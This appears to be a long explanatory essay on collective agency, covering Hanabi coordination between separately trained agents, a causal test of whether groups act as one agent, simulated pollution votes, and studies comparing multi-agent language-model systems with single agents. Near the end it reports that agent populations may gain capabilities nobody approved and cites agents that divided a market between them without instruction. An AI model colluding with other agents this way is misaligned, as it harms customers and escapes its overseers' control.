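An observer can predict the players' moves more easily from their convention than from their goal. "A red or yellow hint means play your newest card" predicts most replies to those hints. "The team maximises its score" is just as short, but to predict a move from it, the observer has to work out the best play, which is hard even without hidden cards. According to *Hanabi is NP-hard, Even for Cheaters who Look at Their Cards* (2016), it is hard even in a version with one player.

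### Partners who trained separately

The coordinator's method is still in use. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) combines it with limited memories and approximate beliefs, because the exact version is usually impractical to compute. In two-player Hanabi, programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves now average about 24.5 points out of a possible 25.

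They do much worse with unfamiliar partners. The coordinator's view assumes that both players know which rules are in force, but which colour means "play" is arbitrary, and separate training runs may settle on different conventions. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. The partners included bots trained on records of human games, from a test introduced in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), and a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular with human players. The figures are average scores, and a game in which the team makes three mistakes counts as zero.

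| Player | With its own copy | With another run | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more randomness in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

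Chirra and colleagues gave the two language models the written conventions, and each model wrote a program that then played without its help. The network in the last row learned by self-play while partly imitating such a program, and it did well with every partner. More randomness in training solved the problem of separate runs but did not solve the problem of human conventions.

Language models that choose each move themselves can also misinterpret one another. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small game of Hanabi in which Gemini 3 Pro pointed out two 1s in GPT 5.2's hand, one playable and one a useless duplicate. GPT 5.2 took the hint to mean that both were playable, played the duplicate and lost the game with a score of zero.

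These results show that a single-agent description can fit a team well but fail when someone changes the team from outside. If we replace one player in an ordinary self-play team with an equally good player from another run, both players still aim for the highest score. But they no longer share the rules that the coordinator was supposed to have given them, and the average score falls by almost nine points.

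### From two members to a hundred

For members with 10 signals and 5 actions who act once, the description grows as follows.

| Members | A different rule for each | One rule for all | Combinations of different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 bits | 23 bits | 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 70 bits | 23 bits | 9.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 232 bits | 23 bits | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ |
| 100 | 2,322 bits | 23 bits | 9.3 × 10⁶⁹⁸ |

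The second column applies equally to the coordinator and to the members described one by one. Each new member adds 23 bits to the description but multiplies the number of combinations by almost ten million. A simple goal may take no longer to state for a hundred members than for two, but finding the rules that best achieve it can quickly become infeasible as the team grows.

In Hanabi, an extra player also makes everyone else's rule longer, because each player now sees another hand. A rule for the first move has to cover nine million combinations of hands with two players and 6.2 × 10¹³ with three. A convention such as "red means play your newest card" would need only a few more words, to say which player the hint is for. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 17 language models in teams of two to five, in which the best models' scores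 mostly fell as teams grew. The paper also cites a steeper drop, from over 20 points to about 15, for specialised programs playing with unfamiliar partners.

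## Five countries that set pollution levels by vote

Newspapers often report that a country wants cheaper oil or opposes a climate treaty. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for such claims. A group is a collective agent if a model with one rational agent predicts what the group does, including after somebody changes its members or their surroundings. The paper applies the test to five simulated countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute, but the test is easier to understand from a program with only two parts.

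### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic program learns by trial and error. Its actor chooses actions, and its critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Neither part has the reward itself as its goal, because the actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one.

Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 80% of the time, and action 0 does so 30% of the time. The good state gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the bad state gives it with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for action 1 and 0.41 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. Swapping the two reward probabilities changes the predictions to 0.34 and 0.69, so the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choice in both cases.

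Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for any such probabilities. The single-agent model is shorter, because it needs three variables (action, state and reward) instead of six. It also explains why the program as a whole seems to aim for the good state even though, under a standard method for finding incentives, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have any reason to influence the state. The single agent has a reason to influence it because its reward depends on the state.

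The proof relies on the critic making accurate predictions for both actions, which its goal doesn't guarantee. The critic isn't penalized for wrong predictions about an action the actor never takes. With the original numbers, the actor could choose action 0 forever because the critic wrongly predicts 0 for action 1. Neither part could do better by changing on its own. If the actor sometimes tried action 1, the critic would have an incentive to correct its prediction.

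### Agents adapt to changes

The test builds on an earlier definition of a single agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right, and it slips to the wrong side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. But a rock that happens to block a pipe won't adapt if somebody widens the pipe.

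Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise tests of agency based on compression, such as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. Those tests use only a system's actual behaviour, so they may classify the rock as an agent that wants to stop the water. There is also little to compress if the system makes only one yes-or-no choice. Both objections are much weaker if the record includes trials in which somebody changed the surroundings. Over 100 such trials, "it goes where the cheese usually is" is much shorter than a list of the mouse's choices, while "it wants to stop the water" gives a wrong prediction whenever the pipe gets wider.

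Jørgensen and colleagues represent these situations as causal games, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events and payoffs with arrows from causes to effects. Each item also has a mechanism. A chance event's mechanism is its probabilities, and a decision's mechanism is the rule the agent follows. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, changes only an event, but changing where the cheese usually is changes a mechanism, and the mouse can change its rule in response.

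In this framework, something is an agent if its rule is rational for its goal, whatever the other mechanisms are. Rational usually means that the rule is a best response, so no other rule would give a higher expected payoff. Anything would count as an agent if we gave it a goal that all outcomes satisfy equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change in the other mechanisms makes it behave differently.

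### Translating outcomes and interventions

To compare a group with a single agent, we need to say which variables correspond. Each variable in the single-agent model stands for one or more of the group's variables, and no two stand for the same one. Some of the group's variables may have no counterpart. A value mapping, τ, translates the group's outcomes into the single agent's. For example, it might turn a thousand votes into one decision. An intervention mapping, ω, translates changes in the members' mechanisms into changes in the single agent's. For example, it might turn a tax on each citizen into a change in what the country wants.

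The single-agent model is a valid abstraction if, for every change *y* that ω translates,

τ(what the group does after *y*) = what the single agent does after ω(*y*).

If we change the group and then translate the result, we must get the same answer as if we translate the change and then apply it to the single agent. This must also hold when we change nothing. If chance plays a role, the group and the single agent must have the same probabilities, and if the group has several stable outcomes, the single agent must have the same ones.

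This is a form of causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example without any agents. A neural network with 13 variables takes two pairs of shapes as input and determines whether both pairs match or both differ. A circuit with seven variables does the same in three steps: it compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results are the same. Two of the network's neurons have equal values exactly when the first pair matches. If an experimenter forces them to be equal, the network gives the same answer as the circuit with its first comparison set to "match".

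The equation covers only the changes that ω translates. The critic in the actor-critic program has no counterpart in the single-agent model. If we make the critic predict 0.5 for everything, the actor no longer gets information about which action is better, but the single-agent model has nothing we could change to represent this. The same problem arose when we blocked one ant's antennae.

### The same goal, but two stable outcomes

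Members who share a goal may still fail to be one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this with a game that we can picture as two boat captains who each tune a radio to channel 0 or channel 1. Each captain gets a payoff of 1 if both use channel 0, 2 if both use channel 1, which is clearer, and 0 if they use different channels. A single agent controlling both radios would choose channel 1. But if both captains are on channel 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. The captains have two stable outcomes and the single agent has one, so the single-agent model is not a valid abstraction.

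The result depends on how the captains reason. If each assumes the other will adapt, both choose channel 1, and the two do count as one agent. The rescuers in the team problem avoided the difficulty by agreeing on a plan in advance.

For two boats, the failure adds only one bit to the description, to specify their channel. In a larger fleet it can add much more, if a channel is useful only when every boat is on it. With four boats, two on each channel is also stable, because no single captain can bring all four together by switching. Ten boats can divide themselves between the channels in 1,024 ways, and 1,004 of these are stable if captains stay put when switching gains them nothing. Knowing that all ten captains are rational and share a goal therefore rules out only 20 possibilities.

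### Two players who toss coins

A group can also lack a goal even when each member seems to have one. This can happen under a toy criterion from an online discussion of agents composed of other agents, by which a decision counts as intentional if some belief and some goal would make it better than every alternative.

Two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each player's decision can have intent. The first player may want to match the second and believe that the second will do the opposite of any definite choice. Choosing heads or tails would then always fail, while tossing would succeed half the time. The second player's decision can be explained in a similar way.

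If both players toss coins, the pair's joint decision can't have intent. Once we treat the players as one agent, there is no opponent to hold beliefs about. Two tosses make the four results equally likely, so their value to the pair is the average of the four values. That average can't be higher than the value of the best result, which the pair could choose directly. But if both players choose heads, the pair does have intent, since it may want two heads.

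This criterion is easier to apply than the one from Jørgensen and colleagues, but it considers only one decision, so an observer can invent a suitable goal afterwards. Two boats stuck on channel 0 would count as one agent that prefers channel 0. We can find the mistake by moving both boats to channel 1. They stay there, whereas an agent that preferred channel 0 would move back.

### Members whose rules never change

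Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' rules never respond to changes in the other mechanisms. This holds for any valid single-agent model in which every possible intervention has a counterpart in the group, provided that the translation doesn't merge different things the group might observe.

The last condition is necessary because merging observations can make a fixed rule appear to change. Suppose a machine always stops at red lights and continues at orange ones. If we translate both colours as "warm", the machine will seem to stop at warm lights more often when red lights become more common.

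The result also depends on what we count as a member's rule. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that somebody has modified to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it can together count as an agent. Similarly, ants may follow fixed rules, but if we count the scent trail as part of the colony's rule, that rule changes when the food moves.

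### The five countries

The simulation has 1,000 citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. If a country's pollution is *q* and the world total is *Q*, each of its citizens values the result at

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*².

The first term is the benefit of polluting production, the second makes each extra unit of production less useful than the last, and the third is the harm from everybody's pollution. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. Each citizen's *a* starts between 0.35 and 0.65, and an intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, reduces it by up to 0.1.

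In the member-level description, all 1,000 citizens play a game, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In the single-agent description of each country, the country has the same kind of goal as a citizen, with its own three numbers *A*, *B* and *D*. Its best response to the others is

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

Adding this up over the countries gives the world total:

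*Q* = ½ × (sum of *A*/*B*) / (1 + sum of *D*/*B*).

These two formulas replace a search for an equilibrium among 1,000 people. They also let us answer questions such as how one country would respond if another cut its pollution.

Jørgensen and colleagues still had to translate an intervention on the citizens into a change in their country's goal. They assumed that interventions change *A*/*B* but not *D*/*B*. To estimate *D*/*B* for a country, they usually intervened only on the other countries and observed how that country responded. They then used a neural network to predict every country's *A*/*B* from the 1,000 reductions in *a*. They trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on another 500.

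The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the level of pollution before any intervention. With average parameter values, the countries together produce about 8.3 units of pollution before any intervention.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Model's error as a share of the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
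| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 5% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 11% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 109% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule (VCG), citizens report their three numbers, and payments between them make truthful reporting each citizen's best strategy. Each country then chooses the pollution level that maximises the sum of its citizens' values. Jørgensen and colleagues call this unrealistic but use it because the right answer is known. The sum of the citizens' goals has the same form as each citizen's goal, so each country is exactly one agent. The remaining error of 0.062 arises because the network learned the translation only approximately.

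Under median voting, each citizen votes for a favourite level, and the median wins. Each citizen's preferences are single-peaked, like those of the committee members who set their club's fee. A citizen's favourite level falls linearly as other countries pollute more, but the slope differs between citizens. The country's response follows the median voter's line, so it can bend when a different citizen becomes the median voter. The single agent's response is always a straight line. The error of 0.142 suggests that the bends matter little, at least for interventions of this size.

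Under the random dictator rule, each country picks one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants. The model performs worse than the baseline because the network is given the intervention but not the dictators' identities. It probably also fit some of the chance variation in its training data. Despite this poor score, each country acts exactly like one agent, its dictator, in any single run. We could identify the dictator of the largest country with 8.7 bits, but we would also need a list of its citizens' goals to look up what that dictator wants.

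### On the way to an equilibrium

The framework describes the equilibrium agents reach, but not how they reach it. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it doesn't naturally cover learning, and that learning programs may cycle without reaching an equilibrium. The definition allows weaker standards of rationality, such as approximately best responses, but the researchers leave those cases and tests on groups of language models to future work.

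This limit would matter even for the five countries. Suppose that every year, each country responded in full to what the others did the year before. After a year of high pollution, all five would cut back at once, and the next year all five would increase their pollution again. With average parameter values, these swings would grow by about 5% a year, and the countries would move away from the model's equilibrium. To find the equilibrium for median voting, Jørgensen and colleagues let each country move only part of the way towards its best response at each step. Real governments may also adjust slowly, but we can't learn from the country model whether they do.

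### A translation longer than the members' description

The country model has 15 numbers, three for each country, and only the 10 ratios affect its predictions. The list of citizens' goals has 3,000 numbers. The network that translates between the two has 1,000 inputs, four hidden layers, five outputs and 260,485 weights, about 87 times as many numbers as the list it was supposed to make unnecessary.

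Counting the network's weights may exaggerate the length of its description, because anyone with the training program and its data could recreate the network. We don't have to count the interventions, since every description uses them. That leaves mainly the 5,000 training results, one for each country after each of 1,000 interventions, which is still more than the citizens' 3,000 numbers.

Under VCG, the translation can be much shorter. A country's *A*, *B* and *D* are the sums of its citizens' *a*, *b* and *d*, so a tax intervention lowers *A* by the total of the reductions in *a*. An observer who knows the 15 totals needs only this one-sentence translation to predict the effect of any such tax. The network's low error therefore supports a short single-agent description, even though the network itself is not short.

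Median voting is less clear. An exact translation must identify the median voter after each intervention. This requires every citizen's numbers, so the translation contains the whole member-level description. The average reduction in each country might be enough for a good approximation, but Jørgensen and colleagues report results only for the large network.

### Translations that can match anything

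Jørgensen and colleagues put no general limit on how complicated ω may be, because they think any limit should depend on the case. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, for any neural network and any algorithm for the task it performs, some translation matches the two.

They also found such translations in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence about Juana and Kristi, followed by "Kristi gave it to", and has to answer "Juana". Models with random weights can't do this, but with a powerful enough translation, they matched an algorithm for the task perfectly under intervention. The match evidently came from the translation. In a further experiment, the translation failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training data.

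Restricting the translation to simple linear maps only partly solves the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model in which one pattern of activity records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and an unrelated pattern controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear translation can join the two, so that changing the gender seems to change the verb, although the model never connects them. They found similar false matches in real models doing grammar and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

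Geiger and colleagues accept even a very complicated match as an implementation of the algorithm, since we can use it to control the system. But they argue that a good explanation should also be compact and help us predict what happens in new circumstances. This seems right for groups too. The 500 test interventions were of the same kind as the 1,000 used in training, so we don't know how well the network would predict the effects of a much larger tax. The network also has one input per citizen, so it would need retraining if anybody moved to one of the countries. Under VCG, the sum can be used to predict the result in both cases.

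### From a hundred citizens to a million

For five countries, the number of parameters grows with the population as follows. The values in the third column hold if the network keeps the same hidden layers.

| Citizens | Citizens' goals | Network | Countries' goals under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 145,285 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 260,485 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 128,132,485 | 15 |

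Each new citizen adds three numbers to the member-level description and 128 weights to the network. A new citizen changes the values of the countries' goals but adds no numbers to them. The sum can be stated in one sentence for any population.

A large population can also have a short member-level description. In this simulation, each citizen's numbers come from three fixed ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. An observer who knows these ranges and the number of citizens in each country can estimate the countries' goals without knowing anything about individual citizens, and the estimates improve as the population grows. The single-agent description then saves few parameters, but it still replaces a game among a million people with two formulas.

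## Groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model in a loop to plan a step, take it, observe the result and plan the next one. Developers often run several agents together, with roles such as coder and critic. These groups are easier to experiment on than swarms or courts, because a researcher can copy a member, change one sentence of its instructions and run the same group 200 times. Researchers have used such experiments to test whether a group has structure that its members lack, and whether one agent could replace the group.

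### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents play a game in which each picks a whole number from 0 to 50 and the picks must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

A single player does well to keep guessing the middle of the remaining range, but a group in which everyone does this usually fails. Suppose there are ten agents whose picks must add up to 163. If they all pick 16, the total is 160, and if they all pick 17, it is 170, so they can alternate between these totals forever. To succeed, three must pick 17 while seven stay at 16.

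Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. The plain groups got the rules and advice to guess the middle of the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

### What the members reveal only together

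Riedl's measures use mutual information, which is the number of bits we learn about one thing by knowing another. If the total always alternates between too high and too low, knowing this round's result gives us one bit about the next.

Information from two agents can overlap or combine. Suppose each guesses high or low. If they always guess alike and the next total depends on that guess, either agent gives us the whole bit, so the information is redundant. If their guesses are independent and the next total is too high exactly when the two differ, one guess tells us nothing but both together give us the bit. This is called synergy. In general,

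total information = redundancy + what only agent 1 tells us + what only agent 2 tells us + synergy.

We can measure the total information from two agents and the information from each one alone, but these measurements give three equations for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of redundancy, and Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that no definition is best for every case.

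One of Riedl's measures avoids the problem by considering the whole group. It marks each guess, and the group's total error, as high or low. Then

score = I(error now; error next) − sum over the agents of I(guess now; error next),

where I is mutual information. If ten agents always guess alike and the error alternates, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, because every guess gives us the same bit. If each guess gives us only 0.02 bits, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

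A group can get a positive score even if its agents don't take one another into account. Suppose each of ten agents guesses at random around an equal share of the target, aiming a fifth of a standard deviation lower after hearing "too high" and the same amount higher after "too low". The group then scores about 0.07 bits, because all ten agents react to the total of their guesses, which can't be worked out from any single guess. To address such alternative explanations, Riedl also compared the groups with shuffled records and with simulated agents that mechanically guess the middle of the range.

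### What the groups did

The score was above zero in all three conditions after corrections for chance and for trends over time, with an overall median of 0.073 bits. This evidence comes from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant score individually, less than the 5% expected by chance.

A second measure, the synergy between pairs of agents, was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of groups with personas and only 18% of groups that also had the instruction to think about others. The groups with that instruction were the only ones in which the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the next total. Riedl attributes this to agents aligning with the same goal, rather than to complex structure among three or more, because the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. The agents in these groups also differed more consistently, with some tending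 to guess higher than others.

GPT-4.1 groups didn't succeed significantly more often in any one condition. Riedl also tested four other models, with the following success rates.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

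Thinking about other agents can also backfire. Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles about what the others would do until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they noticed themselves reconsidering more than once.

Among the GPT-4.1 groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups that had both did better. This fits the game, in which agents have to aim for the same total while making different guesses.

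### Why integration isn't yet a goal

The results suggest that describing the ten agents separately, without their interactions, would leave something out. They don't show that the group believes or wants anything. Plain groups had clear synergy even though their members were poorly aligned. Mutual information also stays the same if we swap the labels "high" and "low", so a group that tends to repeat its errors can score as high as one that tends to correct them. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which also arises in simple systems such as contagion.

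Before ascribing a goal to the group, we would want to change the target halfway through and see whether the group adapts, as the causal definition of a collective agent requires. Even if the group adapted, its goal wouldn't be new, because every agent's instructions already contain it.

### One model playing every part

In many groups, all the agents are copies of one model with different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single copy can reproduce everything such a group does. At each step, the copy receives the instructions of the member whose turn it is and everything that member would have seen. The same model with the same input produces each possible message with the same probability. Each message becomes part of the next input, so the single copy continues to match the group at every later step. The proof assumes that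 tools behave predictably, that whose turn comes next depends only on the visible record, and that the model either makes no random choices or makes the same ones in both cases.

Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, using group designs that another program had found by searching. The table gives scores out of 100 and the cost of running each full test.

| Task | Group's score | One agent's score | Group's cost | One agent's cost |
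|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.39 | $0.28 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.13 | $0.70 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.34 | $2.04 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.44 | $0.53 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.77 | $0.35 |

One agent costs less because it can reuse text it has already processed, whereas separate agents must each process it again. The costs are estimates that assume this reuse works perfectly. The single agent and the group differ by almost four points on HotpotQA, although according to the theorem they should behave identically. This is probably because the single agent keeps the whole conversation, so in each role it sees more than the corresponding group member would.

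In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) replaced groups of three or four agents with a single request to a model. Li turned each agent's role into a skill, with a short description and instructions for using it. On average, the single request used 54% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and took half as long. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on GSM8K and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. Both versions scored 100% on HumanEval, but Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax. The method doesn't work for groups whose members have private information, oppose each other in a debate, answer independently or run on different models.

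The single agent in these experiments still needs the instructions for every role. It uses less computation than the group, but its description is about as long.

### The same budget for one agent and for many

Five agents that debate use far more computation than one agent that answers once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how much of the apparent benefit of groups comes from the extra computation. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Across the nine studies, groups scored on average 4.2 percentage points below single-agent methods that used several samples or a matched budget.

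The audit's own experiment gave each agent different evidence, the condition in which debate should help most. The debating group did worse than a placebo group that exchanged mismatched messages, and worse than picking one of the four answers at random.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of group the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

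| Thinking tokens | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens leaves almost no room for reasoning. Above that, a single agent did best on average, with some exceptions. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the ordinary single agent on the harder set of questions at every budget of 500 tokens or more.

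Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a theorem from information theory. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from. An agent that makes perfect use of the full text can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only messages about it.

### Where one agent starts to fail

Real models don't use long or messy texts perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the text with random ones, agents working in sequence did better than one agent.

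In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model how an agent's chance of an error rises as its text accumulates. In their illustration, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time, and its chance of an error rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. A group can avoid this rise by bringing in a fresh agent that reads only a short summary, but each handoff has about a 2% chance of losing something important. If a fresh agent takes over every five transactions, these figures imply the following chances of checking the whole ledger correctly.

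| Transactions | One agent | A fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen then measured the two kinds of error for a real model on a similar task and predicted that the group would start to win at 10 steps. The group won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They ran no tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover remains untested.

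An agent can also have too many skills to choose from. Li found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Similar skills caused most of the errors, and with 20 clearly different skills the models made none. Sorting a large library into categories raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%. Newer models may well choose accurately from larger libraries.

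Whether a group helps also depends on how good the single agent is. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), they found that groups tended to help when the single agent solved fewer than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt when it solved more. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because any group looks helpful next to a single agent that scored badly by chance. The later paper avoids this problem by measuring a model's ability on separate tasks.

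### Equal scores and equal behaviour

A replacement only has to perform as well as the group, but a description has to predict what the group does, including its mistakes. Tran and Kiela's data show how much these two requirements can differ. On 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone was right 33% of the time, and a sequence of Gemini agents was right 29% of the time. The results for individual questions follow.

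| | Group right | Group wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One agent right | 265 | 124 |
| One agent wrong | 72 | 714 |

If we used the single agent to predict whether the group would be right, we would be wrong on 196 questions. Listing those exceptions takes about 760 bits, while listing the questions the group got right takes about 1,010. The single agent therefore gives us some information about the group, but far less than we would expect from their similar scores. Even when both were wrong, they often gave different answers. An agent that answered every question correctly would be an excellent replacement for the group, but it would describe the group very badly because it would not predict any of the group's mistakes.

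The theorem by Xu and colleagues guarantees that the single agent behaves the same as the group, but only because it takes each member's role in turn. Its description therefore still has to specify every member, even though one model plays them all.

### Could a population acquire its own goals?

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that populations of agents may acquire collective capabilities that no member has and nobody approved. Groups can do things that their members can't. Anchan and Sen cite work by Meyerson and colleagues, whose agents completed a million-step puzzle without an error by handling one step each. No single agent comes close to doing that, but people deliberately designed this group to do it.

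The evidence on goals is weaker. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Ashery and colleagues in which populations of agents settled on shared conventions and developed strong collective biases, although the individual agents were unbiased. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed these biases. But a shared convention may persist only because no agent gains by switching alone, even if another convention would be better for all of them. Moving the whole population to another convention would help show whether the population prefers the first.

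Lee and colleagues also cite agents that divided a market between them without being told to, which is worrying for customers and regulators. But if each agent was already trying to make a profit, dividing the market was a new joint strategy for pursuing a goal they already had.

Sceptics regard many groups as loose aggregates. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that copies of one model with different role names don't automatically provide independent evidence. Riedl and Rosas add that identical, perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. The comparisons at equal budgets support this view, but they mostly measure how well groups answer questions. A population could develop a harmful convention even if it answered questions no better than one agent.

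Lee and colleagues doubt for a different reason that societies of AI agents exist yet. They consider a software team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer to be the smallest unit that acts independently, because no agent in it has an objective of its own. Their argument supports describing the team as one agent, but the team's goal comes from the people who built it.

### More agents and more roles

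For the guessing game, the table shows how many bits it takes to record every guess and how many it takes to record only the total. The last column gives the number of terms in a full decomposition of the information the agents provide.

| Agents | Every guess | The total | Terms in the decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 bits | 7 bits | 4 |
| 3 | 17 bits | 7 bits | 18 |
| 6 | 34 bits | 8 bits | 7,828,352 |
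| 10 | 57 bits | 9 bits | more than 10⁴¹ |

The total stays short, but a complete account of how the agents' information combines quickly becomes impossible to compute as agents are added, which is why Riedl examined only pairs and triples. Identical members are easy to describe, since "ten copies of this model with these instructions" is hardly longer than the same phrase for two. Each persona adds a paragraph to the description, but Riedl found no sign that it mattered which personas a group had, so the description can probably leave them out. In a team with distinct roles, every new role adds instructions, whether they belong to a separate agent or to a skill.

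In Riedl's preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent also lowered the group's odds of success by about 8%. The description "the group finds the target" therefore has more exceptions as the group grows. Larger honeybee swarms, by contrast, choose the better site more reliably.

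## One human mind described as a group

We can also ask whether one person is better described as several agents. If we describe Maya as wanting to finish her thesis, we predict that she will spend Saturday at her desk. If she often meets friends instead, we can list those Saturdays as exceptions, or we can describe one part of her as wanting to finish and another as wanting company. The second description adds a goal and a rule for which part gets its way, so it is shorter only if the added goal and rule together take fewer bits than the exceptions they replace.

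### Parts with and without goals

To explain some exceptions, we need a part of the mind that has no goals. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the mind contains modules, which are fast, automatic processes that each handle one kind of input and can't use what the rest of the mind knows. To predict how such drawings will look to Maya, we need to add one rule about arrowheads. Ascribing a goal to her visual module wouldn't help, because the illusion stays the same no matter what is at stake.

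Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes parts that look more like agents. In the section *The World of Blocks*, a child's mind contains an agent called Builder, which makes towers with the help of simpler agents such as Find and Grasp. A later section, *Conflict*, adds Wrecker, which knocks things down. If there is nothing to smash, Wrecker can first get Builder to make a tower, using a means to an end as we expect something with a goal to do.

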